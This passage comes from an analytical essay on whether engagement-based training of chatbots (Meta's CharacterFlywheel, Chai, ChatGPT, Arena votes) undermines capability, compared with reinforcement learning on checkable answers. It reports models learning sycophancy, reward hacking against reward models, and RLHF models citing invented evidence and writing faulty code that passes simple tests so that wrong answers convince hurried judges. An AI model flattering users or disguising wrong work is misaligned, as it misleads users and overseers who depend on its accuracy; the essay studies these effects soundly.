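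The company now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible precaution, but the table doesn't support the exact limit, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user chats and were among the most successful. Version 12 stands out for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for version 14. But with only eight versions, a rule based on the gap would also be a guess.

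Surprisingly, version 12 did about as well as version 11 on most benchmarks. It scored 85.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 85.2% for version 11, and its score on a test of competition mathematics did not change. It lost 7.4 points on one of two programming tests but gained slightly on the other. Over-optimisation mainly damaged what Meta was trying to improve. This counts against the idea that a model pushed too far towards engagement must lose its general abilities first, but it also means a developer can't rely on benchmarks to reveal the problem.

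Meta also found that a model can pick up bad habits that the reward does not directly encourage. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

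### Did the model get worse at other things?

*CharacterFlywheel* compares version 7 with Meta's standard Llama 70B model, which had been through ordinary post-training. An appendix gives scores for later versions, and version 14 is the last with a full set.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
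| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 94.8 | 93.1 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP | Basic Python exercises | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions a program can check | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

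Version 7 scored lower than the standard model on all eight tests. Its losses were small on easier material but reached 17.5 points on MATH and 7.4 on GPQA. Critics would expect roughly this pattern, since a chatbot can entertain people without being able to solve an olympiad problem.

The apparent loss of 19.4 points on MBPP is probably too large. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the standard model's score as 86.0 on a cleaned-up selection of 378 problems, but the same model scored 75.4 on the original MBPP. If Meta gave version 7 the original test, as the label suggests, the real gap is about 9 points. The MMLU comparison may understate the loss. The standard model's 83.6 comes from a test with five worked examples, while version 7's score is labelled as having none. Without examples, but with room to reason, the standard model scored 86.0. The three-point difference on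 HumanEval could easily be chance, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the margin of error at about six points either way.

By version 14, after seven more rounds of engagement training, the model had overtaken the standard model on MMLU and ARC Challenge and closed about half the gap on MATH. If engagement training steadily reduced general ability, these scores should have fallen.

The exception is MBPP, where the score dropped from 70.0 in version 8 to 55.8 in version 14, while the HumanEval score ended where it started. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, so a general loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. Perhaps the model became worse at handling MBPP's format, but *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't investigate the cause.

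Instruction following clearly improved. The IFEval score rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7 and 86.7% in version 14, almost level with the standard model. In a separate test, testers mildly provoked characters to see whether they would break their assigned personality or rules. Violations fell from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. This ability is useful outside social chat, but training for engagement doesn't explain all of the improvement. Annotators also marked and rewrote replies that broke a character's instructions, so Meta was training for instruction following too.

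### Was engagement to blame for the lower scores?

The comparison with version 7 gives almost no evidence of how training on the behaviour of millions of people affects a model's other abilities. Version 7 came before the public launch, when Meta relied on annotators and internal chats and had tried only a few early versions on small groups of users.

Meta also mixed in Llama's ordinary post-training data to protect the scores. Training on engaging replies alone might have caused much larger losses. The standard model had been through a complete post-training programme that included mathematics and code, so the table compares two models whose training differed in many ways. To isolate the effect of engagement, Meta would have had to train a second model on the same chats with the same methods, but ask annotators to rank the replies by accuracy.

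The recovery is just as hard to interpret. Between versions 2 and 3, the GPQA score rose from 26.5 to 41.3 and MMLU rose by eight points. Version 2 dates from March 2024, before Meta had released any Llama 3 model, and version 3 dates from shortly after the first Llama 3 release. A better starting model is a more likely explanation for these gains than training for engagement. The 405-billion-parameter models may also have helped raise later scores.

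Training on chats can lower a model's test scores even when nobody is trying to make it more engaging. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three small models on 15,870 public conversations with ChatGPT. They rewrote the replies to be warmer in one condition and left them unchanged in another. A small Llama model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 39% to 25% after training on the unchanged replies but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. A DeepSeek model's score fell from 82% to 55% with the unchanged replies and to 59% with the warm ones. The third model, from the Qwen family, lost almost nothing in either condition.

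Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual problems in the tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, the DeepSeek model stayed at 82% even with warm replies. Meta's early losses in mathematics could have a similar cause, since few people ask a fictional character to solve competition problems. However, Meta's model was much larger, and larger models may lose less ability in further training.

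Benchmarks also seem to miss some of the harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on them. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly did not fall. But on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user mentioned a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

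The two studies point to different causes. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of their models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, and the retrained models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth itself does the harm. Shi and colleagues found that training on unchanged replies could do as much damage as training on warm ones. Both findings can be right, because the cold-reply test used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion. A short, direct answer is also closer to what a factual test requires than an ordinary ChatGPT reply is. Warmth probably does some harm of its own, and small models can lose ability when trained on unsuitable chat data, whatever its tone.

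Neither study rewarded engagement, but models commonly become warmer when engagement is rewarded. In Meta's project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. None of the benchmarks in the table includes a user who is upset or insists on a wrong answer, so a model could become more agreeable in the harmful way without scoring lower.

### What happens when users' own reactions supply the reward?

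Two other studies relied much more directly on users' behaviour. The earlier one is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. They then trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep chatting. GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

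The paper is rather unfinished, with a few results still printed as "X%", but its A/B tests were large. Conversations became up to 70% longer. A 30-day test compared three reward models, each aimed at a different user signal. The figures below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users who came back on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
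|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. Users who ask for a different reply are making a small complaint about quality, and avoiding those complaints doubled the gain in retention. This somewhat supports the optimists' view that users who stay for weeks are responding to more than tricks that prolong a chat.

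Irvine and colleagues did not measure general ability, and their method could not have changed GPT-J's abilities, because the reward model only selected among replies that GPT-J generated and GPT-J's parameters stayed the same. Poor selections could still make the product less accurate, but removing the reward model would restore the original chatbot.

The later study did change the chatbot's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant to earn "love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later.

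Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. It predicted real users' responses well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the correlation between its average score and the change in hearts was 0.95. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

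In an A/B test with at least a million messages per version, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the most aggressive one received 28% more. Hearts were still rare, since a 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The replies became more cheerful but not longer. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages with that word were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The most aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

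Meta chose its signal because it was linked with people coming back, but the assistant learned from it to end conversations, while training on Chai's signal had made them longer. Training for engagement produces whatever tends to accompany the recorded behaviour.

Han and colleagues did not report any benchmarks of general ability either. The closest measure is the score from their helpfulness reward model, which fell from 1.53 in the original version to 1.46 in the middle version and 1.28 in the most aggressive one. The percentage drops they give, 4% and 16%, mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, but the gaps between scores can be converted into preference rates. They imply that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time over the middle version's and about 56% of the time over the most aggressive version's. This modest loss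 of perceived helpfulness could come from unwanted goodbyes as easily as from wrong answers. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so this part of the reward did little to encourage accuracy.

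## Do users prefer the more capable model?

Users liked GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, far more than OpenAI's own tests had suggested they would. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices between two replies shown side by side in ChatGPT, which collected millions of these comparisons a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered a version on LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, it did far better than expected. ChatGPT's daily users also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a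 "'wow' bump".

This account comes from unnamed insiders and gives no figures for the tests. It shows only that one part of GPT-4o's training made the model much more popular without making it noticeably better at hard problems. GPT-4o may still have been more capable than earlier models. Users may also have been right to prefer the new version, since somebody who mostly wants help with emails has little reason to care about science tests, and it may well have written better emails.

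### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a later update to the same model in more detail. When OpenAI trains a chatbot with reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals for things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

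A modest change in how the training signals are weighted can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up data scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the thumbs-up data has 10% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points higher overall. The two replies tie when the thumbs-up data has one third of the weight. At 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, and every round of training pushes the model further towards flattery.

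OpenAI had little warning that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Results on its maths, coding and chat tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and started withdrawing it the following Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

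Users liked the update in the test, but OpenAI withdrew it partly because of their feedback over that first weekend. Users may have tired of the flattery as they used the model more. Neither reaction is strong evidence about the model's ability to solve problems, and OpenAI had no reason to think that ability had changed.

### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard that GPT-4o climbed is now called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. Developers care a great deal about the results. In a December 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" (Tangermann, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*). By June 2026, the site's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin,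 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

Arena calculates its ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but on a scale like the one used in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should get about 64% of the votes between them. A lead of 20 points means about 53%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The site fits all the ratings together, so it can compare models it has never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by another 100, A should get about 76% of the votes against C.

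A vote depends mostly on things other than which model is better overall. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that, in data from Arena, differences between the models' averages account for only 9% of the variation in responses' scores. The rest is variation among responses from the same model. A single vote is therefore a very poor guide to which model is better, though thousands of votes together can be a good one, except where most voters share a taste that a developer can exploit.

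### Climbing the leaderboard without a better model

Developers can also benefit from luck. Every rating has a margin of error, so a developer who privately enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score that is too high. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 2 million of the site's comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck mattered, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

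Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the luckiest of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average. That is enough to pass several close rivals, but it amounts to only three extra votes in every hundred. The gain is larger if the versions differ, because the developer can then pick the one whose style voters like best. How much larger is unclear, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Most of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

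In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for conversation took second place. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site later added it. Both versions were Maverick, so the 30-place gap probably reflects tone and presentation much more than underlying ability.

Presentation matters elsewhere too. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own voting site and found, in *RSI Arena*, that the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has corrected for style. The correction uses the votes to estimate how much differences in length, headings, lists and bold text each help a model, and the rating reflects only the part of the model's success that those differences can't explain. On Huang and colleagues' site, an assistant trained by NVIDIA led its closest rival by 21 points before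 the correction, but the two were almost level after it, at 1,095 and 1,094.

This correction may remove too much, since an answer can be longer because it is more complete. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. When one answer had more bold text than the other by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its odds of winning were 11% higher, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Adjusting for all the measured features, which also included vocabulary and sentence structure, moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

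However, the researchers found no evidence that the ranking adjusted for bold text and answer length matched independent capability tests any better than the raw one did. If these features were only distractions, removing their influence should have improved the match. More capable models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some evidence of capability along with the bias.

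### Do votes and benchmarks agree?

Over several generations of models, users have broadly preferred the more capable ones. GPT-4o set record scores on the leaderboard in 2024. Schechner and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 moved well ahead of OpenAI's models there in November 2025, and Tangermann notes that it also beat OpenAI's strongest models on benchmarks. A new generation often brings improvements that anyone can see, such as code that runs, and a model that can't produce working code will have trouble winning votes on coding tasks through a pleasing style. Votes are a weaker guide to ability when two models are close, since a gap of 20 or 30 points could easily come from style or luck.

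*RSI Arena*, a recent study, gave ten AI agents the same pretrained NVIDIA model and up to six days to turn it into a useful assistant. It then tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and asked people at a conference and online to compare them without knowing which was which. The rank correlation between the votes and progress on the benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

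Epoch AI, a research group, compared 17 benchmarks with one another and also found a median rank correlation of 0.73. On these figures, users' votes agree with benchmarks as well as benchmarks agree with each other. With only ten models, though, the true correlation between votes and benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

How well the votes agree with a test also depends on what it measures. The votes had a correlation of 0.95 with WildBench, a test of chat scored by another model. They did not track competition mathematics, where the assistant with the best score on the 2026 AIME, a contest for school students, came eighth out of ten with voters. Voters who don't ask such problems have little chance to reward skill at them.

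In the second half of the experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes and conversations involving its own assistant, and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants improved against NVIDIA's in the votes, even after the correction for style, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median change of 2 points on a scale where the original pretrained model scores 0 and NVIDIA's assistant scores 100. Assistants that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19).

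The assistant trained by a DeepSeek model gained the most with voters. It went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 points behind, which raised its expected win rate in their contests from about 23% to 45%. Its typical answer also grew from 61 tokens (the small pieces of text that models write) to 508. Some of this improvement was probably real, because 61 tokens is only a few sentences and many questions need a longer answer. But a fuller explanation doesn't raise the score on a benchmark that checks only the final answer.

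Singh and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier. They gave three copies of a small language model the same total amount of training, but with different amounts of data from the leaderboard. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions from the site's users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a Llama model of similar size.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
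|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned to do well on the leaderboard without becoming more capable in general. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak. MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learns in pretraining, so a short round of later training was unlikely to change the score much. A reasoning test would have been more informative.

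The strong correlation in the first half of *RSI Arena* is consistent with the weak one in the second. Good training tends to make a model both more capable and more pleasant to use, so votes and benchmark scores rise together. Once a developer trains on the votes, the model can become more popular without becoming more capable. A leaderboard can therefore be a fairly good measure of capability for models that nobody has trained to win votes, but a poor reward for training the next one. The insiders' account of GPT-4o fits this pattern.

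### Popular answers and correct answers

*Blending Is All You Need*, a study from early 2024 by Lu and colleagues, shows that a chatbot can need little ability to hold users' attention. The researchers combined three small models, with 6 or 13 billion parameters each, on the companion app Chai. The system picked one at random to write each reply, and that model could see everything the others had written. In a 30-day A/B test, the mixture retained users better than an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

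Picking one of the three models at random can't solve a problem that none of them can solve, so the mixture was not more intelligent in that sense. It probably offered more variety, which helps a lot in a conversation with a fictional character but very little with a tax return. As a comparison between models, the result is now only of historical interest, because all of them are long out of date. Work on the same kind of product has moved on to training one model over many rounds, as Meta did with its social chatbot.

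This gap is easy to find in companion apps, because there is often no correct reply. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tests for it in tasks that do have correct answers. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or each solution to a programming problem. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but they were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

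A simple formula shows how approval can rise by itself:

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, h is the share of correct answers that people accept, and f is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 60%. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 64% of them, approval rises to 72% while the model is still wrong half the time.

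The trained models had learned to make wrong answers look right to a hurried reader. Some wrong answers to the reading questions cited invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs were hard to read but passed the simple tests a person would think to try. These were small models by today's standards, and developers now train models for programming largely by running the code, a check that faulty programs are much less likely to pass. The finding still applies to work that nobody can check automatically, and it is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim that users can't judge work beyond their own competence.

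*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of what people like, but it has less to do with ability than its size suggests. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on the forums Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes, then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

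When the models tried to write more popular answers, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real forums, answers with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing got more votes, and answers with more explicit reasoning did slightly worse. A program trained to recognise popular answers from the models' attempts failed on the real ones, with a correlation of −0.07.

But when Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of answers, one from a model and one from a forum, the participants preferred the model's answer in about 60% of pairs and thought it looked less human in 93%. So the explicit reasoning that earned few votes on a forum did not stop people from choosing an answer in a direct comparison. People scrolling through a forum may want entertainment, while people comparing two answers may want the more useful one. If so, a company that measures engagement by upvotes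 will train a different model from a company that measures it by side-by-side choices.

The study can't show whether people prefer correct answers, because it measured how explicit an answer's reasoning was, and a wrong answer can still come with a long explanation. It also measured engagement by votes for human writing on forums, which is different from how often people return to a chatbot.

### Why most ChatGPT users lost automatic reasoning

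OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were furious. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) described losing GPT-4o as the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less gushing, but many people found it cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Complaints on Reddit don't show that most users prefer a friendly model to a capable one. People had also grown used to GPT-4o, and some thought of it as a friend, so almost any replacement might have upset them. When OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that the newer GPT-5.2 was now the most popular choice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Being the default must have helped GPT-5.2,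 and in January OpenAI had also made the fast version more conversational. A company can often change a model's tone without changing its abilities, so users who dislike a model's cold tone may not object to its capability.

GPT-5 also came with a router, a program that sent simple questions to a fast model and complicated ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The router raised use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

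Some people disliked having a company choose for them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that users had little reason to trust OpenAI with this decision, since platforms tend to push people towards the cheapest option. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

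In December 2025 OpenAI turned off automatic switching for everyone on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Those users then got the fast model unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) quotes a source who said automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question, and most consumers apparently don't want to wait. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, told WIRED that showing someone "thinking dots for 20 seconds" is "just not very engaging".

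OpenAI also had a financial reason, because reasoning models cost more to run and free users don't pay for them. The company said feedback from users on the two plans showed they preferred the ordinary chat experience. Both motives may have played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. But OpenAI kept the router for subscribers on its more expensive plans, who help pay for the extra computing and probably bring more difficult work.

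One explanation for all this is that people choose speed and tone for easy tasks and ability for hard ones. Waiting for a slower model makes sense when

V × (p_slow − p_fast) > c

where V is what a correct answer is worth to the user, the two p's are each model's chance of giving one, and c is the cost of the wait. To somebody who values their time at $18 an hour, 20 seconds cost 10 cents. If both models can write a perfectly good email, the slower one isn't worth even that. If the slower model is 30 percentage points more likely to get a tax return right, and a mistake would cost $50 to sort out, then waiting is worth $15.

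Most people who want a quick email are right to choose a fast model, so its popularity doesn't mean they are indifferent to intelligence. Developers seem to make similar trade-offs. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis that deserves only modest weight, found no relationship between benchmark scores and usage among 26 popular models on OpenRouter.

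But this explanation doesn't fit well with how the router was supposed to work. It was supposed to send only complicated questions to the slower models, and people should have been willing to wait for those answers. If daily use fell anyway, the router may have sent too many easy questions to the slower models, or users may not have been able to see what they had gained by waiting. OpenAI has not published the figures that would distinguish the two, such as how users reacted to slower answers on questions of different difficulty.

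The second possibility would give less reason to hope that users will reward ability when it matters. People decide whether to wait based on the improvement they can see, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that they often can't see it in difficult work. A user who gets the wrong tax figure of $2,789 in two seconds, with neatly set out working, has no obvious reason to wait 20 seconds for the correct $2,792.

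## What has made models more capable since 2023?

Most of the progress since 2023 seems to have come from training that didn't reward a model for pleasing its users. At OpenAI, the gains up to late 2025 came mainly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from giving models longer to think. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly too. This is limited evidence against engagement as a route to general intelligence, because nobody has put the same effort into engagement training and compared the results.

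### What human feedback did for GPT-4

In 2023, people had good reason to think that almost all of a model's ability came from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams before and after its training on human feedback. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

This result doesn't fully support either side. Training on people's preferences added almost nothing to the model's exam scores, as critics of engagement would expect, but it didn't lower them either. OpenAI did not compare free-response answers, and multiple-choice exams barely test skills this training is meant to teach, such as following instructions. The comparison also covered only one kind of post-training, and a different kind soon produced much larger gains.

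### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes that other kind in detail. The Chinese company took a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It scored 86.7% when it answered each question many times and gave its most common answer.

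The reward followed simple rules. For maths problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For coding problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

One of the problems DeepSeek printed asks for the sum of the real solutions of

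√(a − √(a + x)) = x

where a is greater than 1. Take a = 3. Squaring both sides, rearranging and squaring again gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four roots: 1, −2, about 2.30 and about −1.30. Squaring can introduce false solutions, though, and only x = 1 works in the original equation, so the answer is 1.

The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the algorithm scores the attempts against one another:

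relative score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. (If every attempt uses the required format, the format reward cancels out.)

| Final answer | What the attempt did | Attempts | Reward | Relative score |
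|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested each root in the original equation | 4 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0 | Added all four roots | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| About 3.30 | Threw out only the negative roots | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then makes the text of the four correct attempts more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. If only one attempt had been correct, its relative score would have been +3.87, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If all 16 had been correct, or all wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

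The model learns to test its roots without being taught to, because attempts that test them are right more often and training makes such attempts more common. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, with 32 problems in each step. During training, its answers grew longer and it rechecked its own work more often. One intermediate version stopped partway through this problem and started the derivation again.

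Scoring answers by user approval would work less well here, because a neat but wrong solution that adds all four roots could easily please someone who can't do the problem. DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen language models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

Checked answers also let the company train for much longer. It penalised the model only very slightly for moving away from the starting model, and every 400 steps it replaced that starting model with the latest version. Training for that long with a reward model would risk the kind of collapse that Gao and colleagues measured. Comparing final answers with the correct ones stays accurate however much the model changes, although a model can still find ways to pass weak code tests with incorrect code.

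R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was poor at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek added examples to imitate and a reward model for helpfulness when training DeepSeek-R1, the model it released. It used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on this reward could lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing better work. Even this reward did not measure engagement, since an earlier DeepSeek model, not users, judged the pairs of replies used to train the reward model.

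DeepSeek also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which people prefer because it is easier to read, but this slightly lowered the model's performance.

### Reasoning models at OpenAI

OpenAI was working on this before DeepSeek. Pachocki dates its first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow, where pretrained models learned to form their own chains of thought. That was more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In the same period, OpenAI was training GPT-4o partly on users' choices between replies, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

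The comparison uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after the first three. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a large amount of text.

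OpenAI published loss figures for its models in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40%. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 has about the same loss as GPT-4, despite being almost three years newer. Since GPT-5.2 was far more capable, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

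GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, are the closest to a matched pair. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the scores are probably from that index.

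The best score on that index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. But OpenAI did more than reward the two models for different things. o3 also thinks for much longer before it answers, and it came out 11 months later. GPT-4o was not a pure engagement model either. The comparison shows how much post-training can add to a model that predicts text about as well as GPT-4o does, but not what engagement training would have added with the same resources.

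Ivanov's study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Roughly half the progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction. The study can't separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

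The timing also fits. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Several changes came within months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The April 2024 date is best treated as approximate, because it falls five months before o1-preview came out.

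### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

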